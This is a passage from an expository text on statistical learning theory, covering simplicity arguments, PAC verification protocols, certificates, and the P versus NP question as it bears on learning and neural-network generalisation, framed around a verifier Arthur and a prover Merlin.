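His 2023 argument treats simplicity as a means to an end. A learner can be sure of finding nearly the best model in a family, whatever the distribution, only if the family's VC dimension is finite, and a smaller VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee. Anyone who wants this guarantee has a reason to choose a simple family, without assuming that the world is simple. Taken to the extreme, this advice would lead to a family with one model and nothing left to learn, so people's prior knowledge of the problem has to determine how small a family they can reasonably choose.

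Often they know too little to choose a small family at all. For this case Sterkenburg turns to structural risk minimisation, a method that arranges many families in order of VC dimension and picks the model with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty. With $N$ families of equal weight, the penalty for a model from a family of VC dimension $d_n$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_n+\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

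Suppose there are 100 families, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and $\delta=0.05$. Treating them as one large family means using 100 for the VC dimension and leaving out the term $\ln N$. The penalty in the guarantee is about 44 per cent smaller than for the one large family if the best model is in the 25th family, and about 2 per cent larger if it is only in the 100th. Sterkenburg argues that preferring simplicity is therefore sensible even for someone who doubts that the truth is simple, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

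In the unlucky case the guarantee may be too weak to use, but the learner can tell, because it knows both the training error and the family of the chosen model. If either is too high, the learner can start again with different families. Arthur can likewise accept a model if the sum is low and reject it otherwise.

The philosopher John Norton objects that appeals to simplicity in science merely stand in for specific facts about the subject. He argues that an ordering of families is useful if it matches the processes that produced the data. Sterkenburg answers that the strategy can be worthwhile even if we aren't sure the ordering matches them, but he grants that we cannot use learning theory to choose the ordering. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos made the related criticism that a small set of models chosen in advance will include one that fits the data only by luck.

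The argument also has a gap, which Sterkenburg acknowledges. He proves that minimising the training error alone cannot give even a weaker form of the guarantee if the VC dimension is infinite. He does not prove that every method that gives this weaker guarantee must trade fit for simplicity, though he finds it hard to imagine one that doesn't.

Modern neural networks are a harder case, because they often generalise well despite enormous capacity and no explicit penalty for complexity. *What is overfitting* (2021) suggests that this is puzzling only if one expects simpler models to generalise better. Sterkenburg's 2026 paper is about the classical theory and leaves the question open. His argument explains why someone who wants a guarantee should prefer simple families, but it gives Arthur no way to certify a good network from a very complex family.

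## Certificates for someone who did not train the model

Arthur's task becomes much easier if he can get a few fresh examples. Suppose Merlin delivers his model and can no longer change it, and new company accounts then come in with the stock returns that followed. Then 90 of these new examples are enough to confirm a true error of at most 5 per cent, whatever the size of the model. Learning such a model can take far more, because the number of examples a learner needs grows with the VC dimension of the family. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that if the family contains a perfect model, learning can require arbitrarily many times more examples than verifying.

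But often no model in the family is perfect. If Merlin's model is wrong on 15 per cent of the new examples, the returns may be so noisy that nobody could do better, or another model from the same family may be wrong on only 5 per cent. Arthur can easily measure the 15 per cent, but he can't work out from it which is true.

### Proving that no model does much better

Write $L_D(H)$ for the lowest true error that models in a family $H$ can reach. Arthur wants to know whether Merlin's model $h$ is nearly the best in the family:

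$$L_D(h)\le L_D(H)+\varepsilon$$

Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of protocol PAC verification. Arthur and Merlin can each draw labelled examples from $D$ and exchange messages. If Merlin is honest, Arthur must obtain a nearly optimal model with probability at least $1-\delta$. If Merlin cheats, the probability that Arthur accepts a worse model must be at most $\delta$, even if Merlin has unlimited computing power. Arthur and an honest Merlin must both run in polynomial time. A protocol in which Merlin sends a single message is the closest analogue of an NP certificate.

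Merlin's task is difficult because $L_D(H)$ depends on every model in the family, and he has to prove that none of them does much better than his. For some families the proof is simple. Take patients with a blood test result between 0 and 1, and models that answer "ill" if the result is at or above some cut-off. Suppose 10 per cent of all patients are ill but have a result below 0.4, and another 10 per cent are healthy but have a result of 0.6 or more. A cut-off above 0.4 gets the whole first group wrong, and a cut-off of 0.4 or less gets the whole second group wrong, so every model in the family has an error of at least 10 per cent. Merlin only has to name 0.4 and 0.6, and Arthur can check the size of the two groups on fresh examples.

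This certificate can understate the lowest error by a factor of two. If the labels are coin tosses unrelated to the test result, every cut-off has an error of 50 per cent. If the results are also spread evenly, Merlin's best choice is 0.5 for both values. Each group then contains 25 per cent of the patients, so he proves only that the error is at least 25 per cent.

### A protocol with a single message

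With one cut-off, Arthur needs as many examples to check the certificate as to find the cut-off himself. He can save examples when there are many cut-offs. Suppose there are $d$ clinics and a model can use a different cut-off for each, which gives a family of VC dimension $d$. The protocol has four steps.

1. Merlin learns a model $h$ with an error close to the lowest possible. For each clinic $i$ he also finds two values $a_i\le b_i$ and the share $\ell_i$ of all patients who fall into each of the two groups there. He sends all of this to Arthur. The shares $\ell_i$ add up to $\ell$, and Merlin claims that no model in the family has an error below $\ell$.
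2. Arthur estimates the error of $h$ on fresh examples to within $\varepsilon/6$, and rejects if the estimate is above $2\ell+\varepsilon/3$.
3. Arthur sorts more fresh examples into $2d+1$ bins. Each clinic has one bin for ill patients with results below $a_i$ and one for healthy patients with results of at least $b_i$. The last bin is for everyone else.
4. Arthur tests whether the examples fit the probabilities that Merlin claimed for the bins, and rejects if they don't.

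If Arthur accepts, then with high probability $L_D(h)\le2\ell+\varepsilon/2$ from the second step and $L_D(H)\ge\ell-\varepsilon/4$ from the last. Together these give

$$L_D(h)\le2L_D(H)+\varepsilon$$

The last step needs fewer examples because Arthur tests a claim about all the bins at once, by counting how often two examples fall into the same bin. Estimating the probability of every bin would take several examples per bin. Suppose Merlin claims that 10,000 bins are equally likely, but half of them are always empty. Among 1,000 examples there are 499,500 pairs, so Arthur expects about 50 matching pairs if the claim is true and about 100 if it is false. He can therefore tell the difference with one example for every ten bins. The number of examples this type of test needs grows only with the square root of the number of bins.

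Goldwasser and colleagues proved that Arthur needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\log d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^6}$$

examples, whereas learning a nearly best model takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$. The weaker guarantee, with its factor of two, does not explain the gap, because learning a model to that standard without Merlin still takes at least on the order of $d/\log d$ examples. An honest Merlin pays for Arthur's saving, since the method for producing the certificate uses on the order of $d^3$ examples, ignoring logarithms.

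For realistic values of $\varepsilon$, there may be no saving in practice. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^6$ is smaller than $d/\varepsilon^2$ only when $d$ is above about 26 billion. Goldwasser and colleagues believe a better test would replace $\varepsilon^6$ with $\varepsilon^2$.

Merlin can hardly help with some families of models. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a family in which every model answers "no" on exactly half of the possible inputs. If the right answer is always "yes", the best model is the one whose "no" answers fall on the rarest inputs, and Arthur can't recognise it without knowing how common the inputs are. If he must end up with a model from the family, he needs as many examples as he would to learn one himself, up to a logarithmic factor.

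### Putting questions to Merlin

Merlin may also have better access to the data than Arthur. Suppose Merlin can run an experiment to find the label for any input he chooses, while Arthur only gets random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues designed a protocol for functions of $n$ bits that are weighted sums of a small number of parities, a broad family that includes decision trees. Under a widely held assumption about noisy parities, no fast algorithm can learn this family from random examples alone.

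Arthur runs a known algorithm that finds the important parities from the labels of particular inputs, and he asks Merlin for those labels. He chooses the inputs so that he already knows some of the labels from his own random examples, but Merlin doesn't know which. If Arthur knows 100 of the labels and Merlin falsifies one label in twenty at random, Merlin has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of escaping detection. Once Arthur has the list of parities, he estimates their weights from his own examples. In this protocol, Arthur's model is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with no factor of two, but the proof requires all inputs to be equally likely.

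### The square-root barrier

One might hope for a family in which Arthur needs only a handful of fresh examples to verify that a model is nearly the best. Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, ruled this out for large VC dimensions. For any family of VC dimension $d$, a protocol that works for every distribution with a failure probability of one third requires Arthur to have at least

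$$\frac{C\sqrt d-c}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labelled examples, where $C$ and $c$ are constants.

To see why, take $d$ equally likely inputs that the family can label in every possible way. In one case the labels are coin tosses, so every model is wrong half the time. In the other, each label leans slightly towards the answer of some unknown model in the family, so that model does a little better than chance. A dishonest Merlin can claim that the labels are coin tosses when they are not, so Arthur must be able to tell the two cases apart himself. An input seen only once gives him no information, because he doesn't know which way its label should lean. He has to see some inputs at least twice and check whether their labels tend to agree, and repeats start to appear only after about $\sqrt d$ draws.

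The published proof gives 0.3 for $C$ and 3 for $c$, but it appears to lose a factor of 16 in rearranging an inequality. Restoring that factor reduces $C$ to about 0.02 and does not affect the growth with $\sqrt d$. For a VC dimension of one million and $\varepsilon=0.05$, Arthur then needs at least about 6,900 examples, many more than the 90 that confirm a low true error.

Mutreja and Shafer also found a protocol in which the number of examples Arthur needs grows no faster with $d$ than this lower bound. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each model outputs "yes" on a union of $d$ intervals. Merlin divides this range into $k=12d/\varepsilon$ cells that are equally likely to contain an input, and sends Arthur a table with the probability of each label in each cell. Arthur checks that the two probabilities for every cell add up to $1/k$, then tests the table against fresh examples,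 as he did with the clinics. If it passes, he uses it to work out the best union of $d$ intervals himself.

The table doesn't show where the labels change within a cell, but this matters only for cells that contain the end of an interval. There are at most $2d$ of these, with a total probability of about $\varepsilon/6$. The protocol guarantees an error within $\varepsilon$ of the best, without the factor of two. Arthur and Merlin need on the order of

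$$m_{\text{Arthur}}=\frac{\sqrt d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2.5}},\qquad m_{\text{Merlin}}=\frac{d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

examples. Nobody has a protocol of this kind for large neural networks. Mutreja and Shafer therefore suggested a different standard, in which Arthur compares the model's error with what a particular training algorithm would achieve on average instead of with the best model in a family.

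### A certificate that anyone can check

If Merlin has thousands of customers, he may not want to answer questions from each of them. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, propose a certificate that he publishes once. It applies to algorithms that learn about the data only through statistical queries, which are requests for the probability that an example has some property. An answer counts as accurate if it is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the true value. Many learning methods, including gradient descent, can work using only such queries.

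A simple example is an algorithm that searches for the median blood test result. Its first query is for the share of patients with a result below 0.5. If the answer is 0.70, the median must be lower, so it checks 0.25 next. If that answer is 0.31, it checks 0.375, and if the answer is 0.52, it stops. The certificate is the three answers, 0.70, 0.31 and 0.52. Merlin can leave out the queries because Arthur can run the same algorithm and see which query follows each answer.

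Arthur then estimates the three shares from his own fresh examples. If his estimates are accurate to within $\tau/3$ and differ from Merlin's answers by at most $2\tau/3$, Merlin's answers are within $\tau$ of the true shares. The algorithm works with any answers that accurate, so its output is valid for Arthur's data.

Merlin needs many more examples because he has to choose his questions as he goes along. As with a reused hold-out set, questions that depend on earlier answers can gradually fit the sample. Arthur knows every question before he looks at his own examples, so he can use the union bound. For $k$ questions, Ngo and Kim give the following costs:

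| | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Merlin's examples | $\sqrt k/\tau^2$, ignoring logarithms |
| Arthur's examples | $\log(k/\delta)/\tau^2$ |
| Length of the certificate | $k\log(1/\tau)$ bits |

With $\tau=0.06$ and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the standard inequality for hold-out estimates gives about 15,300 examples for 1,000 questions and 23,900 for a million. Arthur therefore needs only 57 per cent more examples for a thousand times as many questions, whereas Merlin needs over 30 times as many examples.

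Arthur's data may come from a different distribution from Merlin's. For example, a hospital in another country can check the certificate on its own patients. If the certificate passes, the output is valid there with high probability. An honest certificate is guaranteed to pass only if the two distributions are the same.

The certificate depends on the theorem's assumption that the algorithm reaches its goal whenever all the answers are accurate, and nobody has proved this for the usual training of large neural networks. If the goal is a low true error, Arthur doesn't need the certificate, because he can test the finished model on his fresh examples. The certificate helps when he can't test the goal directly, for instance when he wants a model that is nearly the best in its family.

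Random choices cause another problem, because Merlin could pick whichever random numbers suit him. Ngo and Kim prevent this by deriving the numbers from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. Their proof assumes that the function is perfectly random and that Merlin's computing power is limited. It covers algorithms that draw fresh random numbers at only a few points, such as those that start from random weights and then proceed deterministically. Ordinary neural network training draws new random batches at every step, and the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of draws.

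Arthur needs fewer examples but no less computing time, because he has to rerun the whole algorithm. The square-root barrier limits how much faster a method within this framework could be. If Arthur can verify a nearly best model with $k$ queries, he needs only about $\log k/\varepsilon^2$ examples, but Mutreja and Shafer showed that he needs at least about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$. The number of queries must therefore grow at least exponentially with $\sqrt d$.

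### Proofs about a score or a training run

So far, Arthur has needed fresh labelled examples. Cryptography can instead give him a proof that Merlin carried out a computation correctly. A zero-knowledge proof also lets Merlin keep the data secret. Tan and colleagues use such proofs for directional sharpness, their measure of how steadily a network behaves under a series of small changes to its weights.

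Merlin first commits to his training data by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, so he can't change them later. A public random seed determines which examples he uses for the disturbances. He then proves that he knows a dataset that matches the fingerprint and gives the model a score below a threshold chosen by Arthur. Tan and colleagues assume that someone has authenticated the data, since otherwise Merlin could invent a dataset that gives a good score. They suggest that Arthur calibrate the threshold on models of known quality for the same type of task.

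The score takes little compute because it can use as few as five steps with eight training examples each. On one graphics processor this took 0.21 seconds, compared with 0.92 seconds for measuring accuracy on the full test set and 210 seconds for an older sharpness measure. For a network called VGG-11, Tan and colleagues estimate that the zero-knowledge proof would take 89 minutes and 15 megabytes of communication, while a proof of the entire training run would take about 118,700 hours, or more than 13 years. They extrapolated these estimates from published figures for another proof system and did not time either proof.

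They also compared pairs of networks that looked equally accurate. In one pair, both networks got 90 of 100 test images right. On the full test set, however, one scored 88 per cent and the other, trained with a tenth of its labels wrong, scored only 75 per cent. The better network's directional sharpness was 29 per cent of the worse one's. An ordinary sharpness score separated them less clearly, with the better network's score at 56 per cent of the worse one's.

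The cryptography is much more reliable than the score. The proof system's error probability is at most $2^{-100}$, but in a test on 1,152 networks, the rank correlation between directional sharpness and the generalisation gap was 0.71, so about one pair of networks in seven was in the wrong order. In the original story, where all the training data are public, Arthur wouldn't need the proof, because he could compute the score himself.

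A proof of the whole training run would not show that the model generalises either. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Merlin may have used skewed data, and that correct training on good data can still produce a poor model. Merlin may also have trained a thousand models and proved only how he trained the one that looked best. But such a proof could make sample compression more practical. If Merlin trained on a few named examples with a procedure fixed in advance, Arthur could check the proof instead of repeating the training, and then use the remaining examples as before.

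### Certifying one answer at a time

Arthur may not need to know how good the model is overall if he can check each answer as he uses it. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It can prove this by adding the numbers $-3$ and $7$, because

$$-3\times1071+7\times462=21$$

Arthur confirms the sum and checks that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. Amit and colleagues used greatest common divisors as their test case for models that prove their answers, which they call self-proving models.

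This certificate needs no assumption about the distribution and has no failure probability. A model that is usually wrong can't mislead Arthur, because he discards every answer without a valid proof. He can also estimate how often the model will give him a valid proof by testing it on new inputs, without knowing the right answers. But the method works only for questions whose answers have proofs that he can check quickly, which rules out medical diagnoses and predictions of next quarter's stock returns.

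Blum and colleagues (2025) use training examples as the proof. Suppose each patient has two measurements and the true rule is a straight line that separates ill patients from healthy ones. Three patients in the training data, at the points (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4), are ill. A new patient at (1,1) lies inside the triangle they form. Any line with all three corners on one side has the whole triangle on that side, so the new patient must be ill too. The three examples are a complete certificate for this prediction, however Merlin arrived at it.

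With $n$ measurements, the same argument works for any new case inside the convex hull of the ill patients, the smallest convex region that contains them all. By a classical theorem of geometry, $n+1$ of these patients are always enough to show this. If one training label might be wrong, Merlin can supply two such sets with no patient in common, because at least one of them must be correct. With many measurements, however, most new cases may lie outside both the hull of the ill patients and that of the healthy ones, where this argument doesn't apply. Examples of both classes together can still settle some of these cases. In the example with two measurements, if a patient at (10,10) is healthy, a new patient at (−1,−1) must be ill, because otherwise the ill patient at (0,0) would lie on a straight line between two healthy ones. Arthur also has to assume that the true rule is linear, which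 the training examples cannot prove.

The table lists what Arthur needs for each kind of certificate and what he learns from it. When Arthur uses fresh examples, Merlin must commit before seeing them, and the conclusion holds with high probability.

| Certificate | What Arthur needs | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a hold-out test | 90 fresh labelled examples | The true error is at most 5% |
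| Values and shares for $d$ clinics | About $\sqrt d\log d$ fresh labelled examples for a fixed $\varepsilon$ | The error is at most twice the lowest in the family, plus $\varepsilon$ |
| Table of cells for $d$ intervals | About $\sqrt d$ fresh labelled examples for a fixed $\varepsilon$ | A model within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the family |
| Published answers to $k$ queries | About $\log k$ fresh examples for a fixed $\tau$, a trusted algorithm and time to rerun it | The output meets the algorithm's goal on his own data |
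| Proof of directional sharpness | An authenticated commitment to the training data and a calibrated threshold | The score is below the threshold |
| Proof attached to an answer | A fast way to check such proofs | This answer is correct |
| Training examples around a new case | Correct labels and a true rule that is linear | This prediction is correct |

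## What follows if learning is in NP

Once Arthur has a sound, complete and fast check, learning becomes a search for a model that passes it. If P equals NP, every search of this kind has a fast algorithm. If not, a good model may exist and be easy to check but take too long to find.

### If P equals NP

For rules with a short description, the length limit already gives Arthur a check, and the consequences of P = NP have been known since the 1980s. He could ask whether some circuit with at most $s$ gates gets every training example right. This question is in NP because the circuit itself is the certificate. With a fast algorithm for NP, he could find the smallest $s$ for which the answer is yes, then construct the circuit bit by bit without Merlin's help. That circuit can't be larger than the smallest circuit for the true rule, so by the Occam bound it will generalise, given enough examples.

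Pitt and Valiant made a more general observation in 1988, which *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) restates. It assumes only that RP equals NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never gives a false yes and misses a true one at most half the time. Under this assumption, a family of rules can be learned in polynomial time, from a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension, if an algorithm with access to an NP solver can list its members efficiently. Almost all commonly studied families can be listed this way.

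The catch is in the number of examples. To describe a gate, one has to name its two inputs and say which of the 16 possible two-input functions it computes. A circuit with $n$ input bits and $s$ gates then takes about

$$s\,\big(2\log_2(n+s)+4\big)\text{ bits}$$

An MNIST image has 784 pixels of 8 bits each, so $n$ is 6,272. The limit of 4,320 bits for 60,000 examples allows about 147 gates, which can read at most 294 of the input bits. The networks that Chatterjee and Mishchenko tested had at least 35 million gates. Arthur would therefore probably find that no circuit within the limit fits the digits, even if P equals NP. If the true rule needs a million gates, the same bound requires about 608 million examples.

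A check that accepted longer models would therefore reduce the number of examples needed. If P = NP, Arthur could use such a check and his 60,000 examples to search all the networks with 335,114 eight-bit weights for one that passes. No check can do this for every function that such networks compute, because a given number of examples can certify only classes of functions with limited VC dimension. Any saving in data would have to come from the kinds of rule and data that occur in practice.

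Learning is a hard search only because the model has to run fast. Blanc and colleagues note that without this requirement every family would be easy to learn, because the learner could leave the search to the model. It could return a program that stores the training examples and, for each prediction, searches for the smallest rule that fits them. Such a program is quick to write but might take longer than the age of the universe to label one image, so Arthur's time limit would rule it out.

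### Easy to check and hard to find

Cryptography provides rules that are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to find. In the 1980s Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced pseudorandom functions. Each function in such a family has a secret key of, say, 256 bits. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish its answers from coin tosses without the key.

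Suppose Arthur's labels come from a function of this kind, and he knows the family but not the key. A learner that predicted new labels noticeably better than chance could be used to distinguish the labels from coin tosses, so no efficient learner can predict them that well. Valiant observed in 1984 that cryptographic assumptions make some learning tasks intractable.

Yet Arthur can check a proposed key reliably, and in a fraction of a second, by testing whether it fits his examples. There are $2^{256}$ possible keys, so by the union bound about 3,600 examples are enough to ensure, with 99 per cent probability, that every key that fits them has a true error of at most 5 per cent. The right key always fits. Learning is therefore an NP search problem here, but nobody can solve it without breaking the cryptography. A fast algorithm for NP would find the key, so if P equals NP, pseudorandom functions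 don't exist.

Kearns and Valiant later used cryptographic assumptions to show that some families are hard to learn whatever form the learner's model takes. They argued that, for practical purposes, whether a family can be learned efficiently stays open until someone finds a fast algorithm or proves this kind of hardness result.

Sometimes only one method of searching finds a task hard. Singhal and colleagues analysed rules that give the parity of 10 unknown bits out of 100. There are about 17 trillion such rules, so naming one takes 44 bits, and about 700 examples are enough to certify it. They proved that a simplified form of gradient training, which sees each gradient only to limited precision, needs a number of fresh examples that grows at least in proportion to

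$$\frac{\sqrt N}{2^b}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible rules and $b$ is the number of bits of precision. Here $\sqrt N$ is about 4.2 million. In an experiment, they trained a network with about 75 million parameters on 100,000 examples of this task. It fitted them all and remained near chance on new ones. But someone who knows that the rule is a parity can find it by solving linear equations, which is how Merlin fitted random labels to evade the circuit check.

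### Whether learning is as hard as NP

NP contains every problem in P, so membership in NP doesn't show that learning is hard. Showing that learning is as hard as any problem in NP requires translating a problem such as satisfiability into a learning task.

Pitt and Valiant did this for learners that must return a model of a prescribed form. For example, a medical rule might select some symptoms from a long list and classify a patient as ill if they have at least a certain number of them. This is a threshold rule whose weights are all 0 or 1. Unless RP equals NP, no fast algorithm can learn these rules if it has to return a rule of the same type. Fast algorithms exist if the weights can be any numbers. Similarly, a more flexible model made fitting easy in the case of Blum and Rivest's three-node networks.

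This matters for certificates because Arthur also prescribes a form when he limits a model's length. A good model short enough to certify may be hard to find even when a longer one is easy to learn from the same sample.

It is much harder to prove that a task is difficult for learners that may return any fast model. In 2008 Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found an obstacle to proving this from the assumption that RP and NP differ. The usual kinds of proof turn a satisfiability problem into one learning task, or into several tasks that are all fixed in advance. If such a proof worked, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger complexity classes built on NP, and most specialists believe that it doesn't collapse. Learning may still be NP-hard, but the result suggests that a proof would need a different approach.

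Blanc and colleagues got around the obstacle by limiting the number of examples the learner may use. Their tasks hide the solution to a logical formula. Each input consists of a formula and a position $i$. For one particular formula, the label is the $i$-th bit of its solution, written in an error-correcting code. For every other formula, the label is 0. If the hidden formula is the small one from the introduction to NP,

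$$(a \text{ or } b) \text{ and } (\text{not } a \text{ or } c) \text{ and } (\text{not } b \text{ or not } c)$$

the solution is 010, the first setting in numerical order that makes it true.

A single example about the right formula reveals which formula it is. A learner with unlimited time can then find the solution by trying every setting, and so predict every label. With many examples, the learner doesn't need to solve anything, because the labels spell out most of the encoded solution. For a formula with $n$ variables, the trade-off is as follows:

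| Number of examples | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| A constant | Exponential in $n$ is enough |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | More than any polynomial, if RP and NP differ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Proportional to $n$ is enough |

Few examples are not enough for a fast learner, because one that needed only eight could be used to solve a formula with 300 variables. Someone could write down eight yes-or-no questions about the formula's encoded solution and run the learner on all 256 combinations of answers. For the right combination, the learner returns a model that gets most of the encoded bits right. The code corrects the remaining errors, and one pass through the formula confirms the solution. This would not work with a learner that needs 300 examples, because there would be about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations to try.

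Together with Pitt and Valiant's observation, this shows that RP equals NP if and only if every efficiently listable family can be learned in polynomial time from a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension. So learning from close to the minimum amount of data is as hard as NP. Under the stronger assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, increasing the number of examples by a constant factor can reduce the learning time from exponential to linear.

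Blanc and colleagues designed these tasks to be hard, so the tasks don't show that learning to read digits is hard. But the trade-off is relevant to Arthur, who receives company accounts only once a quarter. He may have enough data to certify a model but too little to find one quickly.

### Guessing until a network fits

The most direct search ignores gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested Guess & Check, which picks all of a network's weights at random, checks whether the network fits the training data, and starts again if it doesn't. They used a small image network with over 10,000 weights, each between $-1$ and 1, and trained it on between 2 and 32 images from two classes.

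The networks that Chiang and colleagues found in this way predicted new images about as well as networks trained by gradient descent that had a similar normalised training loss. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't. On this view, a network generalises mainly because of its architecture, and the training algorithm matters less.

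Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found a flaw. Starting gradient descent with weights between $-1$ and 1 makes the network's outputs very large, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network fits the data, and training practically stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, gradient descent from this start gave an average test accuracy of 83.6 per cent, compared with 82.8 per cent for guessing weights at random. With a standard choice of starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent. The standard choice didn't improve guessing, because rescaling a layer of their ReLU networks doesn't change the answers.

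They also trained the networks found by guessing further with gradient descent, which improved test accuracy in almost every case even though these networks already fitted all the training data. Wider networks did better after gradient descent, whereas guessing gave about the same accuracy for every width. So with this little data, only a small minority of the networks that fit generalise really well.

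Peleg and Hein couldn't go beyond 32 images, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. If each guessed network labelled every image by coin toss, one that fits 16 images would turn up about once in 65,536 guesses, and one that fits 32 images about once in 4.3 billion.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) reached 600 images by estimating the number of fitting networks instead of waiting to find one. Each weight in their networks had only two possible values, and the networks had to recognise ten classes. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, which gives $2^{75{,}958}$ possible versions. The method, borrowed from physics, moves from network to network by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it reaches a combination of training and test accuracy, it slightly increases the penalty on that combination.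 Once all combinations occur about equally often, the penalties give an estimate of how many networks have each one. The longest computation took 645 hours.

The table gives test accuracies for the smallest network on MNIST. "Typical" is the most common accuracy among the networks that fit every training image.

| Training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent on all images at once | Gradient descent in small batches |
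|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent's advantage shrank from about 30 percentage points to 13.5 when it trained on all the images at once, and from 27.4 to 6.7 when it trained in small batches. The pattern was much the same for the other networks and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with a few exceptions. For example, the gap grew slightly between 300 and 600 images for one deeper network on MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. The trend can't be safely extrapolated from 600 images to 60,000, or from two-valued weights to ordinary ones.

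### Why a typical fit can be good

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple code to explain why a random network can generalise even though a large network can compute so many functions. Suppose every program is stored in a string of 1,000 bits, but the computer stops reading at the first end marker. A program of 50 bits, including the marker, leaves 950 bits free, so $2^{950}$ strings encode it. A program of 900 bits is encoded by only $2^{100}$ strings. A random string is therefore much more likely to encode a particular short program than a particular long one, although all strings are equally likely.

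Neural networks have the same kind of redundancy. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the network's output. So a function that needs only a few neurons corresponds to an enormous number of weight settings in a large network.

Let $p$ be the probability that a network with random weights computes exactly the true rule. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a random network that fits $m$ examples has a true error below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

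$$m>\frac{\ln(1/p)+3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For example, take a yes-or-no task with 100 inputs and a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, no constant terms, and 16 possible values for each weight, including zero. This network has 101,000 weights. Suppose a network with only three hidden neurons computes the true rule. The large network also computes the rule if three of its neurons copy the small network and the other 997 have outgoing weights of zero. These conditions fix 300 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, so $p$ is at least $16^{-1300}$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, about 72,400 examples are enough. A union bound over all settings of the large network would require 5.6 million.

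The proof treats the guesses as a list written before the data is seen. A network that computes the true rule is likely to appear among roughly the first $1/p$ entries. The algorithm stops at the first entry that fits the data, so it chooses from about $1/p$ models, and the union bound only has to cover those.

This suggests an intrinsic check, although Buzaglo and colleagues don't propose one. Before anyone draws the data, Arthur publishes a random number generator and a seed, which together define a numbered list of networks. Merlin sends the number of a network that fits the data, and Arthur reconstructs it. In the example, the number takes about 5,200 bits, compared with 404,000 bits for the weights. This is the length check with a different code, so it's sound for every distribution. But Merlin would have to try up to about $10^{1565}$ networks to find the number. If he uses gradient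 descent instead, he gets a network but can't look up a number for it.

The theorem needs a small network that gets every label right, but such a network may not exist for real data with wrong labels. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the approach to deep networks with continuous weights and to data in which an adversary has changed some labels. A single setting of continuous weights has zero volume, so they had to show that the small network still works when all its weights change slightly.

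For clean data, the error in their result is at most of the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{m}$$

ignoring logarithms, where $w$ and $d$ are the width and depth of the small network, and $W$ and $D$ those of the large one. With a fixed share of changed labels and a suitable choice of depth, the bound is of the order of that share times $W$. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong and the network is 100 neurons wide, this gives no useful guarantee. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could feasibly run the random learner. They study it to find out how much of generalisation doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

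### Typical models and the worst ones

A theorem about typical fits cannot give Arthur a certificate for an arbitrary model. Buzaglo and colleagues also bounded the share of fitting networks that have a true error of $\varepsilon$ or more. With high probability over the sample, it is below

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon m-\ln(1/p)}{6}\right)$$

In the example, with 100,000 training examples, this share is less than $10^{-100}$, so someone who picks a fitting network at random will almost certainly not pick a bad one. But at least $10^{120{,}050}$ settings of the network fit the data, so there could still be more than $10^{119{,}000}$ bad ones.

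Merlin can choose which model to give Arthur. Chiang and colleagues report that their small image network can fit all its training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. If Arthur accepted every model that fits the training data because nearly all of them generalise well, Merlin could give him this one. A sound check has to reject such networks, however rare they are.

Arthur could rely on the theorem if he knew that Merlin had drawn the network at random from those that fit, but the check would then be extrinsic. The numbered list avoids this problem because a small number is evidence that the search was limited, and Arthur can verify the number without trusting Merlin.

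The volume hypothesis has a related weakness as an explanation. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a model generalises depends on the data it will be given, so one can't tell from the training set alone which region of weight space holds the good models. They regard a bias towards simple functions as more basic, since it depends only on the architecture and how the weights are drawn. On this view, good models occupy most of the space when the true rule is simple.

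### Better guesses

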